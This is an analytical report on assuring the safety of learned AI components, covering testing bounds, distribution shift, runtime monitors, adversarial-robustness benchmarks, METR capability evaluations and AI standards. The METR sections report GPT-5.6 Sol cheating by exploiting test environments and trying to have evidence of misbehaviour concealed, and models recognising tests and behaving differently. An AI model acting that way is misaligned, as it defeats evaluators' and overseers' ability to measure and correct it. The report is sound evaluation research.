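A developer might argue that a retrained component is not a new product, and that the good record of earlier versions should count as evidence. Bayesian statistics allows this, because an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in. In a simple case of the model that Littlewood and Strigini use, a system that has run for T hours without failing has a probability of (b + T)/(b + T + t) of running another t hours without failing. The assessor's initial belief sets b, which has the same effect as b hours of failure-free operation before the test begins.

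With no credit for prior belief, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. To have an even chance of surviving a million hours after the same test, it needs a credit of 999,000 hours. Nearly all the confidence then comes from the assessor's prior belief, which needs its own justification.

For a retrained component, the credit would come from its earlier versions. If every version were certainly no worse than the one before, and conditions of use stayed the same, all the hours would count towards the latest version. Forty versions in the hypothetical fleet would accumulate 864 million hours over about ten years, which supports a claim of 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. But if the assessor sees a 1% chance that any given retraining made the component worse, the chance that at least one of the 39 retrainings did so could be as high as 39%, far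 above the 5% that the statistical test allows. To keep the total below 5%, the assessor's doubt about each retraining would have to be no more than about 0.13%.

Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have developed conservative Bayesian methods for problems of this kind, where an assessor rarely has grounds for a complete probability distribution over possible failure rates. The methods require only a few beliefs that the assessor can defend, such as 90% confidence that a new version is at least as good as the old one, and then use the most pessimistic distribution that fits those beliefs. This keeps the assessor from unknowingly relying on a convenient assumption, but the assessor still has to justify the beliefs.

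Showing that a change has not made a system less safe is harder for a learned component than for ordinary software. A programmer who fixes a bug can see which lines changed and analyse what they affect. Even then, Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that in some large systems a further fix eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Retraining can change every parameter in a network, so engineers cannot identify a part that stayed the same. They can rerun the old tests, but those cover only situations somebody has already thought of.

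A record of successful retrainings is limited evidence that the next one will succeed. If a method has succeeded n times out of n and the assessor knows nothing else about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, after 11 good versions there is still a 1 in 13 chance that the twelfth will not be good enough.

### Data in place of a specification

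Testing alone cannot support the strongest claims, so engineers also read conventional software and compare it with its specification. For a learned component, they have only the training data, which never cover every input. The National Academies committee points out that safety therefore depends on a kind of smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs. Some learning algorithms do not reliably behave this way.

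It is also hard to tell which inputs the data cover. A camera image consists of a great many numbers, and every image is quite far from every other when compared pixel by pixel, so engineers cannot find gaps in the data simply by measuring how far a new image is from the nearest training example. The National Academies committee notes that many projects make this worse by using data collected for another purpose. Engineers also cannot find the gaps by examining the network. They can see that it extracts useful features from images, but they have difficulty determining exactly what they are.

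The committee proposes specifying how much data a component needs and how the data must vary. Engineers would divide the operational domain into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing in rain, and require lower error rates where mistakes would do more harm. A separate team would collect the verification data and alter image backgrounds to check whether the component relies on something irrelevant, like the snow behind the bears.

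This would be an improvement, because ordinary training reduces the average error and so tends to give up accuracy on rare cases to gain it on common ones. The committee considers this tendency a main reason why current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, and wants them to maintain verified accuracy throughout their operational domain. But the testing bound applies to each scenario separately. To show an error rate below 1 in 10,000 in each of 1,000 scenarios, the team would need 30,000 error-free trials per scenario, or 30 million in all. Moreover, in an open environment such as a city street, the list of scenarios will never be complete.

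### Distribution shift and novelty

Distribution shift can make a valid test result misleading. Suppose a delivery vehicle's detector fails dangerously once per 100,000 hours of heavy snow and never otherwise. In the city where the fleet operates, it snows heavily 0.1% of the time, so the overall failure rate is 10⁻⁵ × 0.001 = 10⁻⁸ per hour. A fleet that runs for 21.6 million hours has about an 80% chance of seeing no failures. The company correctly claims a rate below 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, then expands to a city where it snows heavily 5% of the time. The rate there is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, well above the claimed limit, although the component has not changed.

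Simulation can produce any amount of snow, but the bound then applies only to simulated snow. The committee lists the difference between simulation and reality as one cause of distribution shift.

A novelty detector is meant to raise an alarm when an input is too unfamiliar for the learned component to handle reliably, but it can miss some of these inputs. It compares each input with the network's internal representation of what it has already seen, and networks learn to represent only what their training task requires. If every lorry in the training images is upright, the task does not require the network to represent whether a lorry is on its side, so the detector may not flag an overturned one.

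A detector for novel objects is hard to test because engineers who can collect examples of a novel object will usually want to train the component on them, and then the object is no longer novel. They can hold some examples back and count how many the detector catches, but the result is valid only if those examples resemble the novel objects that appear after deployment. The committee found that nobody can check this assumption in advance.

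A detector that recognises when the system has left its operational domain is easier to evaluate, because engineers can collect examples from outside the domain. They still have to assume that these examples are representative and choose a setting that catches nearly every departure without constant false alarms.

A component used in an open environment will inevitably encounter new kinds of object, so the committee wants developers to identify these during operation, collect data on them and retrain the component. This conflicts with the need for a long record of failure-free operation, because each retraining produces a new version. Safety itself requires some of these updates, so developers would face this conflict even without commercial pressure to update frequently.

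The committee also wants learned components to report how uncertain they are, so that the rest of the system can act cautiously. A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down until it can see better. For this to work, the component must be well calibrated. If it lists the places a pedestrian may go next with 99% probability, the pedestrian must go to one of them 99% of the time. Even with perfect calibration, one such list in a hundred will be wrong, and the calibration holds only while conditions resemble those in which engineers calibrated the component.

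### What proofs cover

A mathematical proof could avoid the testing bound, because it covers every input of a certain kind at once. For neural networks, researchers mostly try to prove local robustness, which means that the network's answer f(x) for a given image x stays the same when the total change to the pixels is no larger than a small number ε. Formally, f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

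This property holds only for the neighbourhood of one image, and it does not guarantee that the network's answer for that image was right. Fog or a change of viewpoint can change the image far more than ε allows. Engineers would rather prove that a network recognises every pedestrian, but it is unclear how to write "there is a pedestrian in this image" as a condition on pixels.

Verification methods are also hard to scale to large models. The National Academies committee reviewed verification research up to an international competition in 2023 and found that researchers had benchmarked the leading method only on small image collections. It judged verification to be orders of magnitude behind the perception models of the time and saw no feasible way to scale the methods to provide meaningful guarantees for foundation models.

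Faster tools would not solve a problem that Littlewood and Strigini raised about conventional programs. A proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Mechanical engineers allow for such errors with a safety margin, for instance by making a beam stronger than the calculation requires, but software has no clear equivalent. Proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI face the same difficulty because they depend on a formal model of the world.

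### Comparing image errors with hourly failure rates

The National Academies committee notes that an error rate of 5% counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, while critical subsystems can have failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The committee calls this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the units differ. The 5% is a share of images. The committee gives no unit for 10⁻⁹, but in this field it normally means failures per hour. (The committee also writes the target as 99.99999999%, which corresponds to 10⁻¹⁰.) A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If every mistaken image were dangerous, a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour would allow one mistake in about 36 trillion images, and the gap would be far larger than the committee suggests.

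But most errors on single images are harmless, and a car normally sees a pedestrian in many images before it has to brake. If a detector had a 5% chance of missing a pedestrian in each image and its errors were independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all of 20 successive images would be 0.05²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶. The errors are not independent, because a detector that misses someone in an unusual coat will probably keep missing them. A detector with a 5% error rate per image could therefore have a very high or a very low rate of accidents.

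To estimate the collision rate, an engineer would multiply how often the car meets a pedestrian for whom it must brake by the probability that the detector misses that person throughout the encounter and the probability that nothing else then prevents the collision. With made-up values of 10 encounters per hour, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, the result is 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour. The committee may well be right that learning alone cannot close the gap, but the testing bound is a better argument for its caution than the two percentages are, because even a developer who had built a good enough detector could not show by testing that it was good enough.

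### Runtime monitors

The chance that nothing else prevents the collision is the part of this calculation that engineers can most easily reduce without understanding the network. Bloomfield and Rushby think that methods such as random testing, which treat a learned component as a black box, give very little confidence, so they turn to the architecture of the whole system. Engineers define a safe operating region using a few easily measured quantities, and a runtime monitor keeps the system inside it. Nuclear engineers can do this without a detailed picture of a reactor's core by monitoring temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity.

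The safety claim can then depend mostly on the monitor. Suppose a learned controller proposes an unsafe action once every 100 hours, and the monitor misses one such action in 10,000. The rate of dangerous failures is 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ per hour. Engineers can support the monitor's miss rate with 30,000 failure-free trials, and can also read the monitor's code if it is simple enough.

A monitor also makes retraining less of a problem, because it can stay the same while the learned component changes. But its past record may not apply to the new version, because the 1 in 10,000 figure has to hold for the unsafe actions it proposes, and these may differ from the old version's. The monitor must also have a safe action available. A car can usually brake and a reactor can shut down, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop.

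The approach works less well when the monitor itself has to interpret the scene. A distance sensor can detect an object ahead but may not be able to tell a child from a plastic bag, and a car that brakes hard for every bag creates a new hazard. Deciding whether a car is still within its operational domain can likewise require a camera and a learned component to recognise fog. The National Academies committee warns that such a detector will also make errors, which could threaten safety.

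Two learned components are also likely to fail on the same inputs, like the N-version programs that Leveson criticised. Let θ(x) be the probability that a component developed in a certain way fails on input x. If two teams develop components this way independently, the probability that both fail is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs. This equals the square of the average failure probability, which is what independent failures would give, plus the variance of θ, which is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others. Suppose each component fails on 1 input in 1,000. If all inputs are equally hard, both fail on 1 in 1,000,000. If all the failures occur in the hardest 1% of inputs, such as pedestrians at dusk, each component fails on a tenth of those, and both fail on 1 input in 10,000 overall.

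Training both components on similar data would make the overlap worse. Using different sensors should help, but Bloomfield and Rushby caution that the safety this adds in a particular system is very hard to measure. The most convincing monitors therefore need no learned perception. They suit a reactor or a fenced-off industrial robot better than a car in city traffic. They are hardest to design for a general-purpose model that gives advice or writes code, because there is often no physical quantity to monitor.

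## Experiments on whether AI safety tests measure what they claim

The testing bound assumes that a test counts every failure and that a system behaves in the test as it will in use. Researchers have begun to check these assumptions experimentally for AI systems, and some widely used tests have done badly. Such experiments have the longest history in work on image classifiers, which are shown deliberately altered photographs.

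### Altered photographs

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed so that a network misclassifies it, though a person would hardly notice the change. The National Academies committee notes that researchers have also fooled vision systems with stickers on real objects. By the time *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a common test, there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which of the proposed defences worked.

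The best-known RobustBench ranking uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplane, cat and truck. The attacker knows everything about the network and may change each pixel value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under the worst permitted change:

(1/n) Σ min 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ], with the minimum taken over all δ for which ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255.

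Here δ is the attacker's change to the image xᵢ, and 1[…] equals 1 if the network f still gives the correct label yᵢ and 0 otherwise. Nobody can compute this minimum exactly for a large network, so RobustBench runs AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks, each applied to the images that the earlier ones failed to break. These attacks can miss a harmful change, so the score is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

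An ordinary network on the list classifies 94.8% of unaltered images correctly and 0% of attacked ones. The best defences do much better on attacked images, but progress has slowed.

| Year of entry | Best robust accuracy among that year's entries |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 66.6% |
| 2022 | 65.8% |
| 2023 | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 73.7% |

The National Academies committee reported in 2025 that the field had not got much above 70%. In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked the 2024 result of 73.71% first and listed no newer entry. Researchers may have reached a limit or moved on to other problems.

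The paper that set the record gives some evidence that robust accuracy has a ceiling. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million artificial images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula that predicts robustness from network size, amount of data and data quality. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of the time.

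They then showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network. The people also scored no better than about 90%, because roughly one image in ten had changed so much that its original label no longer fitted. The human study was small, so the figure is approximate, but it means part of the shortfall on RobustBench comes from the test. A fair target is about 90%, and the best network is about 16 points below that.

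### How far to trust the RobustBench score

Because the score is an upper bound, a better attack can lower it. One entry scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would be the record, but fell to 73.10% under an attack adapted to its design. Another fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. Four other defences score below 2%, and two had appeared at leading conferences. AutoAttack gave lower figures than the original papers for almost every defence Croce and colleagues examined, so researchers who test their own defences tend to overrate them.

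Corrections also spread slowly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of 186 defended networks, names the 75.28% entry as the most robust and does not mention the lower figure.

RobustBench may also be too harsh. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack alters images so strongly that even simple detection programs can spot nearly all of them, and a real attack would usually fail. A system that rejects altered images could then be safer than its network's robust accuracy suggests. This is a fair objection to using the score to estimate real-world risk, but Croce and colleagues claim only that resistance to small changes is necessary for robustness, not that it is sufficient.

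Bunzel's main finding is that more robust networks are less accurate on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, defended networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than undefended networks of the same or a similar design. On a harder collection with 100 classes, the gap was 17.5 points. About half of these comparisons use a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one. When Bunzel used only exact matches, the gaps were 7.9 and 14.0 points.

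The network with the highest robust accuracy so far misclassifies 6.3% of unaltered images, compared with 0.5% for the best undefended network of any design. An engineer who chose a pedestrian detector by robust accuracy alone might therefore get one that makes more mistakes when it isn't under attack. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is, which engineers have to establish through hazard analysis because benchmarks can't measure it.

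### Measuring what a general-purpose model can do

RobustBench at least has a clear definition of a wrong answer. Tests of general-purpose models often try to measure something broader, such as whether a model could carry out a dangerous project without help. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier AI, uses the time horizon for this. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the procedure. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, and records how often it succeeds at each. It then finds the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. The calculation fits a curve of the form

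P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the probability is 1/2.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in this way. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

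| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the range the tasks can measure |

The upper end of the middle interval is 285 forty-hour weeks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

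The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a model's result. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the tester drops those five tasks. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so the scoring rule alone determines whether these tasks are longer or shorter than it. Dropping the cheating attempts also loses information. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks.

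None of the three rules fixes this, because a model that cheats on a task may or may not have been able to solve it honestly. When a developer argues that a model is too weak to be dangerous, the serious mistake is to underestimate the model, and METR's usual rule can do that. METR did conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but the test designed to support it was inconclusive.

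OpenAI also had a legal right to review and approve METR's post. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and that the review changed none of its conclusions. It still warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Tests that wear out

Cheating worsened METR's existing shortage of tasks that are too hard for the models it tests. A test needs such tasks to find the limit of a model's ability. METR (2026) released its first set of tasks in March 2025 and presented results from a revised set in January 2026. Within weeks, the revised set was running short of hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, solved some of the hardest ones. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66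 hours.

A developer of aircraft software can use the same test methods for decades. When an AI test stops being useful within months, developers have little time to learn whether its results predict anything, so the speed of AI progress directly explains a lack of settled practice. METR has responded with harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newest evaluations, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

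METR's original tasks also differ from real work in ways that longer tasks will not fix. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of these differences: all the tasks can be scored automatically, none involves other agents, and very few penalize a single mistake. The last difference matters most for safety, because one mistake in a safety-critical system can cause an accident. A 50% success rate is also useless as a safety target, and even the 80% required by another version of the measure is far below what engineers require of a brake.

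Two later findings suggest that results on such tasks do not fully carry over to less tidy work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Naam, compares benchmark trends with data on research tasks inside OpenAI. In his reading, models there managed much shorter tasks than the trends implied, and the gap was growing. In a more direct check, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

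A time horizon may understate what a model can do, because the tester counts cheating as failure, or overstate it, because real work is harder than the test tasks. A safety engineer who doesn't know which error is larger cannot correct for either.

### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a boiler under inspection, a language model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, reported that models' awareness of being tested rose during training. If a model also misbehaves less often in tests as training goes on, the reason may be that it has become safer or that it has become better at recognising tests.

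A pass is weaker evidence of safety if an unsafe model can recognise the test. Suppose a safe model always passes, while an unsafe model always passes when it recognises the test and fails 90% of the time when it doesn't. If the unsafe model recognises the test with probability r, it passes with probability r + 0.1(1 − r). For an assessor who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is unsafe, a pass lowers that chance to 9% if r = 0, 35% if r = 0.5, and 48% if r = 0.9. In the last case, a pass is almost no evidence that the model is safe. Repeating the test does not help if the model recognises it every time.

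METR saw substantial awareness of this kind in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment, but still found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. METR argues that if OpenAI's monitoring caught the cheating, it would probably also have caught something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. This is weak evidence, because concealed behaviour is harder to catch than open behaviour, and OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to have evidence of misbehaviour concealed.

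METR says it could become more concerned if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks outsiders can tell whether such a model is behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour only if they have deep access to the developer's internal systems, which the usual evaluation before release does not provide.

### People and models as reviewers

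When tests are inconclusive, more depends on the reviewers who judge the evidence. Traditionally, they read a safety case and decide whether its argument holds. An experimenter can measure how well they do this by planting known flaws in a safety case, giving it to several reviewers separately, and counting how many flaws each one finds. Two reviewers who each approve 90% of cases at random will still agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so a high rate of agreement can be very weak evidence that reviewers are reliable.

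Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that organisations use terms inconsistently in AI safety cases, so one team's "robustness claim" may differ substantially from another's. Reviewers could then disagree about a case because they understand its main claim differently. Lee and colleagues also observe that many AI systems have no established right answers to test against, and that developers often argue instead that a system is no worse than whatever it replaces. The older system may never have been certified either. They propose a common set of claim types and templates, which should make cases easier to compare but does not ensure that the arguments are correct.

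Using AI to help reviewers has its own risks. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that both novices and experts rely too heavily on automated systems and that training alone does not prevent this. It also cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations from an AI made people more likely to accept its recommendation, whether or not it was correct. A reviewer who receives a fluent AI summary of a safety case might therefore find fewer flaws in the case, though these studies did not test this directly.

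A second model is not a fully independent check on the first. Tan cites a comparison of more than 350 language models in which Kim and colleagues found substantially correlated errors. Errors were highly correlated among larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Leveson described the same weakness in N-version programming. Newsroom America also reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task in METR's November tests. A safety case is a different kind of argument, but judging one also requires noticing when a conclusion does not follow from the evidence.

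### A narrow use with fixed checks

The failed tests described above mostly tried to establish a general property of a model, such as its robustness, capability or good behaviour. Engineers can often avoid having to establish such a property by checking each of the model's outputs. Tan tried this on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing spar, the main beam that runs along a wing. He divided the work into 17 units and decided before the run which of them AI could do, what checks its output had to pass, and what would happen if the output failed.

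An AI model wrote the program that generated the spar's geometry. It passed all 23 fixed checks at the first attempt, and conventional software then calculated the stresses. The stresses were within favourable limits, but Tan did not count that as a pass. Such software divides a part into a mesh of small pieces, and its results are trustworthy only if they stop changing as the mesh gets finer. There was not enough evidence of this, so the decision went to an engineer.

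The framework's own author carried out this single run and does not claim that the workflow as a whole is dependable or the structure safe. One success cannot show that the model's failure rate is low. As with a runtime monitor, confidence in the result depends more on the checks than on that rate. Tan warns that even a perfectly reliable checker can miss part of what the engineers need if they left it out of the formal rule for the requirement.

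The plateau on RobustBench and the confusion over GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon do not count against a method like this, which works because engineers can define the correct geometry of a spar and measure the result against it. Most of the advice people seek from a general-purpose model has no comparable definition of correctness.

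## What the technical standards for AI require, and how long they take

Checks like those on the wing spar become settled practice once an industry agrees on them and writes them down. Committees have been trying to do this for learned components since at least 2019. The content and publication dates of their documents show what engineers agree on so far and how slowly they reach agreement.

### Aviation

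SAE International, which writes standards for vehicles and aircraft, and EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. SAE calls it G-34 and EUROCAE calls it WG-114. The committee's first report was due within six months, according to its EUROCAE web page, *WG-114*. The report came out late, in December 2020 according to EUROCAE or April 2021 according to the committee's own slides.

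The report is a "statement of concerns" about existing certification rules. SAE International and EUROCAE's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), summarise the problem for a meeting with the FAA. People design conventional avionics software for others to read and audit, and a reviewer can trace the source code to the functions it serves. Standards such as DO-178C rely on this tracing, but nobody can directly understand the design of a complex trained model or trace its low-level details to a functional need.

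In December 2024, the committee released its second publication, a 25-page taxonomy titled *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2024), which is "not intended to provide guidance, objectives, or safety considerations". After five years, the committee had published a description of the problem and a vocabulary for discussing it.

The third document, the guidance for developers, is numbered ED-324 at EUROCAE and ARP6983 at SAE. A first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited public comments until mid-September. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June 2026, but in June EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still counted ED-324 among the standards under development. In October 2026, EUROCAE listed it as a draft with a new target of 31 December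 2026. The use cases meant to show developers how to apply it are now due in June 2027, about a year later than planned.

The committee's slides describe Draft 7, from August 2025, and the final text may differ. Under that draft, a developer treats one or more trained models, together with the data processing they need, as a single "machine learning constituent". Everything outside the constituent follows the existing standards. The developer first does the usual hazard assessment for the aircraft function, then sets requirements for performance, data quality and process, and finally meets a list of objectives, which is longer the more severe a failure could be. After training, the model counts as software.

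The draft covers only supervised learning completed before the component enters service. It excludes components that keep learning in use and defers reinforcement learning to a second issue. Large language models also appear to fall outside it, because their training begins with unlabelled data.

The draft also restricts use by the severity of a failure. Aviation grades the rigour of development from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure has no effect on safety. Developers may use the draft only for level C and below. Level C corresponds to a "major" failure, which guidance for large aircraft allows at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the testing bound, showing this rate takes 300,000 hours without a failure, or 125 days with 100 units running continuously. The limit therefore keeps learned components roughly within the range where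 testing can show that they meet the required failure rate.

But the ceiling works only if the hazard assessment is accurate. Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS as "major", and a company that similarly underrated the hazard from a learned component could apply ED-324 to something that should be outside its scope. The first issue of ED-324 also leaves out human factors, which EUROCAE plans to cover in a separate report. Other aviation standards deal with pilots in general, but a learned component raises new questions, such as whether a pilot can tell when it is wrong.

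The statement in the slides that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance" is hard to defend. It equates safety with reliability, which Leveson criticised earlier software standards for doing. The hazard assessment and the system-level requirements make this less of a problem because they determine which errors matter, but a developer who concentrated on the thresholds alone could miss a hazard that no threshold measures.

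The committee's caution fits the state of research. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 project, evaluated current verification and validation methods and described uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

### Standards for the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Some are stand-alone systems for purposes such as hiring or law enforcement. Others are safety components of products already covered by their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices. The Act states what a system must achieve, and harmonised standards are supposed to specify how. If a company follows a standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must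 presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. The burden of proof then shifts to the authorities, according to the European Commission.

The Commission sent its request to two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. That was more than a year before the Act became law. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and set a deadline of April 2025. That month, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025), a trade union newsletter about the drafting committee's work, warned of delays. The drafts had not yet gone out for public consultation.

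Some of the delay came from a decision to write new standards rather than share the work with international bodies. The committee declined to develop the standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC because of "the specificities of the European context", according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024). An international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed, but the Commission found that its goals and definitions did not match the quality management system that the Act requires. There are good legal reasons to write new texts, since they have to fit the law and a company that follows a harmonised standard gets legal protection. But the committee had to negotiate from the beginning on subjects where other committees had already done some of the work.

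In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedure. Normally, national standards bodies comment and vote on a draft during a public enquiry, the committee revises it, and the national bodies then hold a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft could now be published after a positive enquiry, and that the committee would address the comments in the next version. The two bodies called this "exceptional and temporary" and said that the enquiry remained open to all national members.

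Shortening the procedure weakens the consensus that gives a standard its authority. A national body may support a draft overall and still find a serious technical error in it. The normal procedure lets the committee correct the error before the formal vote, but under the shortened one, companies may have to follow the flawed version until the next one appears, and authorities may have to presume that those companies comply with the law. Having no standard would also have been bad, because each company would have to interpret the Act's general requirements for itself. The harm from the change depends on how quickly the second versions arrive.

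Outsiders also objected to the secrecy of the process. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the drafting more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The first standard for the Act, on quality management, came out in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, nearly three years and five months after the request. The standard covers governance, documentation and control of a system's life cycle. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that following the standard gives a presumption of conformity only with the Act's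 article on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it claims that the standard "changes everything", because a company can document its procedures perfectly and still sell a detector that misses pedestrians.

The standards that bear more directly on how a system behaves were further behind. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards authority, still showed those on risk management, logging, human oversight, cybersecurity and data quality as under development. The committee had finished a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists. In early December 2026, Arthur Cox still described the quality management standard as the first that the Commission had cited.

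### The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules

The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The legislators said they did this because standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up national authorities. They did not give the pace of AI progress as a reason.

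ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reports that the Commission originally proposed to link the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support. The proposal set the same two dates as the latest on which the rules could start. Parliament and Council dropped the link and kept the dates. Companies therefore know when the rules will start, but the rules could again take effect before the standards are ready.

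The law also has a grace period. A company that has put one unit of a product on the market before the rules apply may keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. If the product has a learned component, the company will have to decide whether retraining it counts as a significant change. If it does, the grace period discourages companies from retraining a component that has started to perform badly in new conditions.

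The EU now handles AI in machinery separately, through its machinery regulation. The Commission must add requirements to that regulation corresponding to those in the AI Act, and these are to apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards exist under the machinery regulation, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act. Aircraft also have their own regulation, so ED-324 matters more to an avionics company than the AI Act's standards do.

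### Documents from ISO, IEC and UL

Makers of cars and industrial machines have had more guidance. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, examines how far IEC 61508's approach to safety functions extends to AI. It classifies AI by its role and by how well engineers can assure the technology. The AI may make decisions within a safety function, only help engineers to develop one, or be separate enough to have no effect on it. Class I covers technology that engineers can assure using existing safety standards, such as a decision tree small enough to read in full. Class II covers technology that needs additional methods, where engineers can identify a sufficient set of them. Class III covers technology for which engineers cannot identify a sufficient set of methods.

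This gives engineers a clear way to state what they do not know, but TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no requirements. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is meant to supply them. In July 2026, Luxembourg's list still showed the series as under development, along with a series on testing AI and a standard for reporting AI incidents. The committee had by then published 44 standards, many of them on terminology, data and management. It had also published a series on a more technical subject, assessing the robustness of neural networks, but functional safety was among the slower subjects.

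For cars, ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that can arise even when every part works as designed, such as a camera missing a pedestrian in low sun, as well as foreseeable misuse. The earlier ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers redesign the system to deal with known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones by testing and simulation, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard applies to any function that depends on sensing the surroundings, whether or not it uses machine learning.

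ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) connects both standards to machine learning. It covers how to derive safety requirements for an AI component, specify and check its data sets, argue that the component is safe enough, and monitor it after release. ISO published it as a "publicly available specification", which needs less agreement than a full international standard and so can appear sooner.

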